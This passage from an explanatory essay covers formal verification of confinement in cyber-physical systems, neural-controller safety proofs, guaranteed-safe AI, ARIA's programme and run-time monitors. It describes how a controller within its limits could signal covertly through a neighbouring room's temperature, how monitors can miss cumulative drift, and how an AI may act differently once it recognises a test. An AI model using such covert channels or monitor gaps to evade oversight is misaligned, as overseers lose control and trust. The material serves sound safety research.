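  {x' = f(x), y' = f(y) & Q(x) ∧ Q(y)} )*
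```

Here `ctrl₂` is the attacked controller, acting on the renamed variables, and y is the copy of x. The arbitrary value c represents a trusted free choice, such as a driver's decision to brake. All such choices are moved to the start of the cycle so that both copies can use the same ones. It remains to prove that if the copies agree on the chosen variables at the start, they agree at the end of every cycle. This is an ordinary dL formula without the named states that dHL uses, so KeYmaera X can check it without modification.

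The attacked and unattacked copies must run for the same length of time, because otherwise they could differ without any attack. If their equations ran one after the other, each would last for its own arbitrary time. Combining the equations gives both copies one clock. This assumes that the attacker cannot change how often the controller runs, which is reasonable for a controller on a fixed timer. The assumption fails for the boiler that cuts out when room 1 reaches 5 degrees, because the command in room 1 determines how long the phase lasts.

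A related restriction is that the program must be able to continue whatever the false reading is. The following program fills a tank to level x, as long as the reading s is at most 5:

```
( s := x; ?s ≤ 5; t := 0; {x' = 1, t' = 1 & t ≤ 1} )*
```

The tank's level starts at 0 and never rises above 6 without an attack, but an attacker who controls s can fill the tank without limit. The combined program stops both copies once the true level passes 5, so one could prove the false claim that their levels are always equal. Xiang and colleagues therefore require that no condition on a continuous phase depends on a variable the attacker can influence, and that tests on such variables cover every case.

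Sharing the free choices makes the proof stricter than H-equivalence. In the valve example, both copies take the same branch and use the same arbitrary value. If they take the first branch, their valve settings differ, so the proof fails, as confinement requires. The result depends on which choices the analyst treats as trusted. A human driver's decision can be shared when the attacked sensor measures cabin temperature. For an autonomous car, the analyst needs a model of how the driving software decides, because the false reading might influence its decisions.

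The last case study applies the method to a car in which the thermostat and the driving controller send messages over a shared internal bus. The bus carries one message per cycle, and a temperature message may use it only if the acceleration command has not changed, so it can only displace a command that would have had no effect. Xiang and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a false cabin temperature never changes the car's position, speed or acceleration, so this design needed no repair.

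The threat model covers a false reading but not a hijacked thermostat computer, which could label its messages as acceleration commands. The case also does not test physical coupling. Its equations for the car's motion do not include the cabin temperature, although in a real electric car the heater and the motor draw on the same battery.

### Comparing systems that run at different speeds

Sometimes it is useful to compare the two systems at different moments. In the main example in Kolčák and colleagues, two cars start from rest one unit from a wall, with accelerations of 1 and 2. The second car is faster at every moment, but that doesn't prove it hits the wall harder, because it has only 1 time unit to gain speed while the first has 1.41. Solving the equations shows that the second car does hit harder, with an impact speed of 2 compared with 1.41 for the first.

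To avoid solving the equations, Kolčák and colleagues slow down the second car's clock so that both cars are always at the same position. If v and w are the two speeds, every rate of change for the second car is multiplied by v/w:

x′ = v, v′ = 1; y′ = w·(v/w) = v, w′ = 2·(v/w).

This is a single system of differential equations, to which the usual dL rules apply. For general accelerations a and b and starting speeds v₀ and w₀, the proof relies on the fact that

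a(w² − w₀²) = b(v² − v₀²)

at all times. They found this equation by a computer search and say that they have no intuitive explanation for it. But a car with constant acceleration a satisfies v² − v₀² = 2ax after a distance x, and both cars have travelled the same distance, so both sides equal 2abx.

The general rule needs a quantity in each system that always increases, such as position, and compares the systems when the two quantities are equal. In the car example, both cars must be moving throughout, so the rule does not cover a start from rest. The verified version therefore starts with both cars moving.

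The rule also works when dL cannot express the exact solutions. In Kolčák and colleagues' second example, one object experiences drag proportional to its speed, and the other experiences drag proportional to the square of its speed. The solutions involve exponentials and logarithms, which KeYmaera X could not express. They proved that the second object is at least as fast as the first at every position, if it starts at least as fast and no faster than 1. If both start at speed 1, then after half a unit of distance the first is moving at 0.50 and the second at 0.61. They also compared a car whose engine weakens above a certain speed with a simpler model that always accelerates fully, so that engineers can use the simpler model as a worst case. They checked these proofs in KeYmaera X 4.7, which they extended with the new rule.

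For confinement, comparing runs by position can hide an attack's effect. If an attack delayed a train by an hour but left its speed at each point unchanged, the comparison would show no difference. The method also cannot force two runs to make the same free choices, and Xiang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

### Bounded attacks

Assuming that an attacker can choose any reading is often too pessimistic, and requiring exact agreement is often too strict. *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chong, Lanotte and colleagues, 2023) and *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2025) use numerical measures instead. The 2025 paper considers attacks of bounded size and defines safety as a margin. *Forward* safety compares the states that the system can reach with the states that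 the safety condition allows. *Backward* safety compares the specified starting states with all the starting states from which the system would remain safe. The paper measures robustness as the amount of safety that an attack removes, and uses distances between the behaviour of the original and attacked systems to help bound that loss.

The car example illustrates the forward margin. Suppose the controller subtracts 10 metres from every distance reading, so that the car always stops at least 10 metres from the obstacle. An attacker can lower the speed reading by at most 1 metre per second, and the car never starts to accelerate when it is faster than 20 metres per second. With the earlier values of A, B and ε, the attacked car may stop up to 5.3 metres closer to the obstacle, so it remains safe but keeps only 4.7 metres, less than half its original margin.

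Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini measure robustness differently, by comparing a system's behaviour with and without perturbations, possibly at different moments. They note that the field has no general tool for verifying robustness because definitions of it vary.

### Making the command arbitrary

Attacks on actuators are less common in this literature, although Lanotte, Merro and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, had already included them in a threat model that focuses on timing. Xiang and colleagues remark in their conclusion that their approach also applies to actuators, but do not work this out. The definition is easy to adapt. Let U be the set of commands that an untrusted controller sends to the plant, and replace every assignment to a command u in U with

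```
u := ∗; ?(0 ≤ u ≤ 1)
```

or whatever range the actuator allows. The range is important. In the car, a false reading still passes through the controller's code, so the acceleration is always A or −B. An arbitrary command enters the equations directly, and without a limit the heater could make either room as hot as the attacker liked.

Decomposition no longer helps, because combining the controller with the plant requires the set H to contain every variable that the plant reads, including u, and `u := 0` and `u := ∗` are not equivalent on any set that contains u. Voting worked for sensors because it removed the false reading before the plant could respond to it.

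H-equivalence also gives the wrong answer for the two rooms. If the original controller is `u := 0 ∪ u := 1`, an attacker who can only switch the heater on and off adds no new runs, so even x₂ counts as robust. x₂ also counts as robust if the heater in the original system is always off but the model leaves v free, because a different choice of v can then give the same x₂ at the end of each cycle as the attack does.

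Self-composition avoids both problems if the two copies start in the same state and share v, while each has its own arbitrary command. Let y₁ and y₂ be the second copy's temperatures and w its command:

```
x₁ = y₁ ∧ x₂ = y₂ →
[( v := ∗; u := ∗; ?(0 ≤ u ≤ 1); w := ∗; ?(0 ≤ w ≤ 1); t := 0;
   {x₁' = -0.15x₁ + 0.05x₂ + u, x₂' = 0.05x₁ - 0.15x₂ + v,
    y₁' = -0.15y₁ + 0.05y₂ + w, y₂' = 0.05y₁ - 0.15y₂ + v,
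    t' = 1 & t ≤ 1} )*] x₂ = y₂
```

Xiang and colleagues' theorem uses the same equalities before and after the program. In this example, the equalities before the program must include x₁ = y₁, but those after it cannot, because the controller is allowed to change room 1. The formula covers every sequence of hourly commands, so it also covers controllers that react to what they measure.

For the two rooms, the formula is false. With u = 1 and w = 0, the two copies of room 2 differ by 0.023 degrees after an hour. No proof technique can change this, but weaker or altered versions are provable:

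- **A tolerance.** The earlier barrier function for two copies of the rooms proves that x₂ and y₂ never differ by more than 2.5 degrees. If trusted hardware limits the heater to 0.2 instead of 1, the same argument gives 0.5 degrees, for any length of time.
- **Exact cancellation in the plant.** The heat pump between rooms 1 and 3 satisfies the formula. Let p be the difference between the copies in room 2 and q the difference in the sum of the other two temperatures. The rate of change of p² + q² is −0.4p² + 0.3pq − 0.3q², which is never positive, so p and q remain zero whatever the pump does.
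- **A trusted compensator.** The decoupling feedback v = −0.05x₁ also satisfies the formula if it replaces the free v inside the differential equation, where it acts continuously.

Trusted software cannot achieve the last result, because it sets v only once per cycle while room 1 keeps warming between updates. With hourly updates, switching the heater from 0 to 1 warms room 2 by up to 0.06 degrees after about seven hours. Updating every minute reduces this to about 0.001 degrees, but the formula for exact confinement is still false.

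## Confining the physical effects of a verified AI controller

A formula that leaves the command arbitrary covers every controller that could send it, including a neural network whose behaviour nobody can write down as a usable rule. Researchers who verify learned controllers usually prove instead that, in a model of the plant, every run under the network's control stays within safe limits, which is a statement of the form [a]P.

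### Safety proofs for neural controllers

A neural network controller turns sensor readings into a command by passing them through layers of simple units. In the common ReLU design, each unit outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, describe the limits of earlier methods for verifying such controllers. Tools that analyse the network alone ignore the physics of the system it controls. Tools that analyse both cover only a fixed period, often just seconds. Learned barrier certificates have no time limit, but nobody had verified them in continuous time for anything beyond simple linear controllers.

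Their own method, VerSAILLE, leaves the physics to a logic prover and the network to a network-analysis tool:

1. Prove in dL that a *control envelope* keeps the plant safe forever. An envelope is a program that permits a range of commands in each state without choosing among them.
2. Take the loop invariant from that proof. This is a set of states that the plant never leaves while the commands stay within the envelope.
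3. Use ModelPlex, a technique for deriving checks from dL models, to turn the envelope into an arithmetic formula that says which commands are permitted in which states.
4. Search the invariant for a state in which the network's output makes the formula false. If there is none, the safety proof for the envelope carries over to the network.

In the two rooms, suppose that room 2 must stay within 2 degrees of the outdoor temperature while its own heater is off, and that a network sets u at least once an hour. A suitable envelope is

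```
(u := ∗; ?(0 ≤ u ≤ 0.8))  ∪  (?(x₁ ≤ 5.7); u := ∗; ?(0 ≤ u ≤ 1))
```

with the invariant 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 6 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. While x₁ is at most 6, the wall cannot push x₂ past 2, because the gain of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 degrees per hour then equals the loss of 0.15 × 2. At x₁ = 6, a heater at 0.8 or less cannot warm room 1 any further. Full power from 5.7 degrees takes room 1 to at most 5.93 within the hour. The network tool then has to look for a state in the invariant where the output is negative, above 1, or above 0.8 while x₁ exceeds 5.7. This question contains no differential equations.

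All the constraints here are linear, so existing neural network tools can handle them. The formulas for cars and aircraft contain products, such as the square of a speed, so Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic. It divides the inputs into regions and replaces each curved boundary with straight pieces. This approximation can produce false counterexamples, which Mosaic removes by checking the exact formula on small regions where the ReLU network behaves like a single linear function. In their aircraft study, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, while a simple rewriting of the formulas could have produced up to 39 trillion.

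### Collision avoidance in aircraft

The study concerns ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. Other researchers had trained neural networks to give its vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Each network has six layers of 45 units each and chooses among nine advisories. The previous advisory determines which network is used. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks against an envelope that earlier work had proved safe in dL. The checks covered an intruding aircraft in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds away.

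Two networks passed, each in about 20 minutes, and the other six failed. Listing every input region where a network violated the envelope took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network and produced 5,259 to 49,428 regions. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb, the network then issued an advisory to descend, and the aircraft nearly collided six seconds later.

Even the two successful verifications cover only intruders in level flight and leave out advisories that declare the aircraft clear of conflict. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found violations in these two networks as well. In another case study, they trained a network to steer an airship through wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

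Networks of 270 units are large for this kind of proof but far smaller than a language model. If a controller is too large to analyse, engineers can put a filter between it and the actuator that uses the formula from step 3 to replace any forbidden command with a permitted one. In the two rooms, the filter would cut u to 0.8 whenever x₁ exceeds 5.7. The safety proof then holds for any controller behind the filter.

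### When a limit is enough

Limiting u to between 0 and 1 keeps the rise in room 2 from a cold start below 2.5 degrees, and one can check this from the record of a single run. But an envelope does not restrict how a controller chooses among the permitted commands, so a controller that respects the limit can still send messages through x₂.

For example, the controller could send a 1 by running the heater at full power for the first 12 hours of a day, and a 0 by leaving it off all day. A program in room 2 reads a thermometer every hour, and each reading has an independent error of 0.5 degrees. The program also has access to the heating v and the earlier messages. A 1 warms room 2 by up to 1.34 degrees, and the best detector would misread the message on about one day in a million. One bit a day is slow, but it is enough to signal to another controller when to act.

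The limit is sufficient if harm depends only on how warm room 2 gets, as with stored food that spoils above a certain temperature, and if the limit accounts for everything else that heats the room. It is insufficient in two common situations. In the first, the signal itself is the harm, because the designers wanted two controllers to work independently or because the heater's controller handles secret data. In the second, some device responds to x₂ well below the limit. For example, if an alarm shuts down the equipment in room 2 when the room is half a degree warmer than usual, the heater next door can trigger it after 5.9 hours. The untrusted controller can then shut down equipment it was never given control of, while room 2 is still two degrees below the proven limit.

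In the second situation, a two-run tolerance smaller than half a degree would be enough. In the first, any tolerance leaves a channel that only noninterference removes, although a smaller tolerance makes the channel slower.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this style of proof to AI systems in general. They argue that testing cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a failure that an opponent later finds, and because the system may behave differently once it recognises a test. Their alternative is a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

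- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which describes the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The aircraft study fits this description, with the equations of flight as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also apply the scheme to household robots, medical diagnosis and data-centre management, where both the model and the specification are much harder to write.

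They explicitly allow specifications to be hyperproperties, so a specification could require confinement. Another suggestion is that a cautious specification could require the AI to have no incentive to influence the outside world. That would not ensure confinement, since the heater's controller has no incentive to warm room 2 but warms it anyway. A confinement requirement has to restrict the controller's effects, whatever its objective.

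Their definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possibilities rather than too few. Safety proofs for such a model also hold for the real system, as do confinement proofs that compare all pairs of runs, but nondeducibility proofs may not.

But extra possibilities can make confinement impossible to prove. Suppose engineers know only that the wall's coupling lies between 0.045 and 0.055. If each copy of the building may have its own value, room 2 can differ by 0.75 degrees between copies when v = 3 and the heater in room 1 is off in both. The formula then fails for reasons unrelated to the controller. The two copies must share one unknown value, which is valid because they represent the same wall.

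Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where none is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. Physical confinement cannot reach level 5 because, for example, any heater would warm every room in some possible building.

### Three claims about confinement

Someone who says that an AI controller can affect only what it is supposed to affect is making three claims, which need different evidence.

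| Claim | Meaning | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| Command confinement | The controller's commands reach only authorised actuators, within a permitted range | Proofs about programs and circuits |
| Plant confinement | Those actuators change only authorised variables | Proofs about a model of the plant |
| Model completeness | The model contains every coupling that matters | Inspection, measurement and monitoring |

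Command confinement is noninterference inside the computer, and labels on hardware and software can support it. Proving it exactly is realistic because designers can build a circuit with no connection between two parts. Verified software has also survived sustained attacks. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, Ammann gives the example of a US defence project that equipped real systems, including a crewed helicopter, with verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system.

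The proofs about neural controllers assume command confinement. In their car example, Teuber and colleagues model the network as a program that reads the distance and relative speed and writes only the acceleration. If the computer running the network could also write to the steering, the theorem would not cover the consequences.

The labelling rules, the matrix test and the two-copy proofs concern plant confinement. This property holds for the heat pump but not for the two rooms.

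No calculation within the model can prove that the model is complete, because every such calculation starts from the model. Deriving the model from the laws of physics, which is level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, would not guarantee completeness either. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics leaves out facts that only observation can supply, such as how an electrician wired a particular building.

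### A shared power supply

Now let builders insulate the wall perfectly, so that the engineers' model becomes

x₁′ = −0.10 x₁ + u

x₂′ = −0.10 x₂ + v.

All the earlier methods prove plant confinement for this model. The labelling rules allow u and x₁ to be high while x₂ is low, every coefficient CAᵏB is zero, and two copies of the model with the same v and the same starting temperatures always have the same x₂.

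The engineers have overlooked that both heaters draw on one supply cable. When the heater in room 1 runs at full power, the voltage drops by about 5 per cent. The output of an electric heater varies with the square of the voltage, so the heater in room 2 delivers about 10 per cent less heat. The real equation for room 2 is

x₂′ = −0.10 x₂ + (1 − 0.1u) v.

With v = 2, room 2 stays at 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature while u = 0. After u switches to 1, the room cools towards 18 degrees, losing 0.19 degrees in the first hour and 1.3 degrees in the first ten hours. This initial cooling is faster than any temperature change the heater caused through the wall.

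All the theorems remain true, but some of them no longer describe this building:

- The proof of command confinement still does. The controller sends u and nothing else.
- A proof that room 1 stays below some temperature still does, because the equation for room 1 was right.
- The proof of noninterference from u to x₂ does not.
- An upper limit on x₂ survives by luck, because the missing term can only cool the room. A lower limit does not. In the model, room 2 never falls below 19 degrees with v = 2 once it has reached 20, but in the building it does so seven hours after the heater next door comes on.

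Testers could easily miss the fault in the finished building. If they switch off the heater in room 2 to get a clean measurement, v is zero, so the missing term vanishes and the heater in room 1 has no effect.

The trusted compensator in the original rooms is also vulnerable because its heater uses the same cable. With v = 3 − 0.05x₁ and the original wall, switching u from 0 to 1 would lower room 2 from 20 to 18.4 degrees.

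The cable is hard to notice, as was the leak that event models of the FREEDM grid missed, but the repair is simple once someone does. The engineers can add the term to the model, which the labelling rules will then reject. They can then either install a separate supply, which restores exact confinement, or limit u to 0.25, which keeps the effect within half a degree.

### Checking the model at run time

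Platzer stresses that a safety proof applies to a real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. ModelPlex addresses this with *monitors*, which are checks that run alongside the system. One kind is the command filter described earlier. Another compares the plant's behaviour with the model and can sometimes reveal a coupling that the model omits.

The idea appears in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018). Let α be one cycle of the model, x the state at the start of the cycle and x⁺ the measured state at the end. The check is whether

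⟨α⟩ (x = x⁺)

is true, that is, whether the model has some run of one cycle that ends in the measured state. This would be too slow to work out from scratch while the plant is running. ModelPlex therefore simplifies the formula in advance, with a proof for each step, until only arithmetic remains. For the insulated room 2 and a cycle of exactly one hour, the result is

x₂⁺ = 0.905 x₂ + 0.952 v

after rounding. A monitor that watches one run cannot test noninterference directly. But here the model fixes x₂ completely once v and the starting temperature are known, so if x₂ departs from the formula, something outside the model has affected it.

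With perfect thermometers, the monitor would detect the shared cable within an hour, from a reading of 19.81 degrees where the formula gives 20. Real thermometers make errors, which the monitor has to tolerate. If each reading has an independent error of 0.5 degrees, the error in this comparison has a standard deviation of 0.67 degrees. A tolerance of 2 degrees gives a false alarm about once every two weeks. With the cable fault and the heater running constantly, the alarm goes off about once every ten days, so it hardly distinguishes a faulty model from a good one. Room 2, however, has lost 1.8 degrees in a day. The monitor misses this because each hourly prediction starts from the latest reading, so the losses never accumulate in the comparison. A second check that predicts a day ahead would be off by 1.8 degrees, which the monitor could usually detect even with these thermometers.

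Free choices in the model have a similar effect. Perhaps nobody measures v, and the engineers cautiously allow it any value between 1.5 and 2.5. The cable fault makes a heater set to 2 behave like one set to 1.8. Because 1.8 is within the allowed range, the monitor accepts every reading. Allowing a wider range thus makes the proof more trustworthy but the monitor less sensitive.

Monitors of this kind cannot detect some couplings. If the cable also feeds a freezer in the basement and the model has no variable for the freezer's temperature, the monitor has nothing to compare. It also cannot detect a dormant coupling until the conditions that activate it arise. An alarm does not identify the cause, since an open window would also make room 2 colder than the formula allows.

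Finally, the monitor reacts after the effect has begun, and the plant may not recover immediately. In the original rooms, if a monitor switches the heater off after ten hours, room 2 continues to warm for another three hours, from 1.00 to 1.16 degrees, because room 1 is still warm. A fallback that has to keep x₂ below 1.1 degrees must therefore act well before x₂ reaches that limit.

### Arguments about world models

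Dalrymple and colleagues raise the obvious objection to guaranteed-safe AI, that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough, and give three replies.

They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and ε = 0.001, this bound falls to 49 per cent after 30 days and to practically nothing after a year. A bound of 99 per cent over a year requires an ε of about one in a million. The formula also suits errors that arise step by step better than omissions from the model. The shared cable is there in every step or in none, so what matters is the probability that the engineers overlooked something of the kind, which cannot be calculated from the model.

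Their next reply concerns the most dangerous scenarios, in which an AI reliably carries out complicated plans. An AI can do this only if the relevant part of the world is predictable, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This is plausible for deliberate plans, though the AI's knowledge may take a form that people cannot audit. The argument does not help with side effects. The heater cools room 2 through the cable without any plan, and a network that learned by trial and error could come to exploit the cable without any person or explicit model accounting for it.

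The remaining reply, and the most persuasive, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and those assumptions are written down in a world model, where others can inspect them. An electrician who reads the equations for the two rooms can ask why there is no term for the supply. If the controller had only been tested, there would be no equations to question. But a written assumption is useful only if someone checks it, and larger systems have more assumptions to check.

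Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the assumptions at run time. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and if they do not, the car switches to a backup controller with a simpler specification. The backup needs its own model, though a less demanding one.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to put the proposal into practice, has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the programme with £59 million. David Dalrymple set it up and is now its technical adviser. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

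Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons for the change in the thesis of May 2026. AI progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely. The programme now focuses on helping AI agents produce verified software and hardware, and is due to end in late 2027.

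ARIA has cancelled a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, a decision that matters more for physical plants, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Existing cyber-physical projects will run to completion, and a few may receive extensions. In place of the second call, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page lists a further £20 million call for teams that build verified security software.

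Most of the new applied work concerns command confinement, one of the three claims. This is a sensible place to start, because the proofs are feasible and any claim about a plant depends on them. But plant confinement now has less support than the original plan promised. The reasons ARIA gives for dropping the call are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not a failure of world models, so the decision is weak evidence about whether the approach would work for a power grid.

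The thesis still includes physical systems among its longer-term aims, and two of its ideas apply directly to confinement. One is a design with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, certified as a whole. The other is a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This specification compares two runs, one with the controller's commands and one without, and is close to the two-copy formula for the rooms with w = 0. Ammann also observes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must then audit carefully.

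### Guidance for operators

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, gives operators of physical plants voluntary guidance on AI. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

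Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether a particular plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they can be unreliable and produce plausible but false statements. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to make sure every process can revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

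Several of the agencies' recommendations support command confinement. Operators should send data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access to it, and should be able to switch off AI features in the equipment they buy. Other recommendations help detect errors in the model. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, and operators should define safe ranges and look for unusual behaviour. The agencies warn that changes in a production process can make an AI model less accurate, just as a plant model becomes less accurate when someone insulates a wall or rewires a heater.

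The agencies recommend moving from test equipment to realistic hardware and only then to the working plant. They also say that simulated controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not need modelling. Confinement concerns those physical effects, so passing a test that does not model them is evidence only about the commands.

Human approval has a similar limit in a slow plant, because an operator who approves a command to the heater in room 1 needs a model to predict how it will affect room 2 by the next day.
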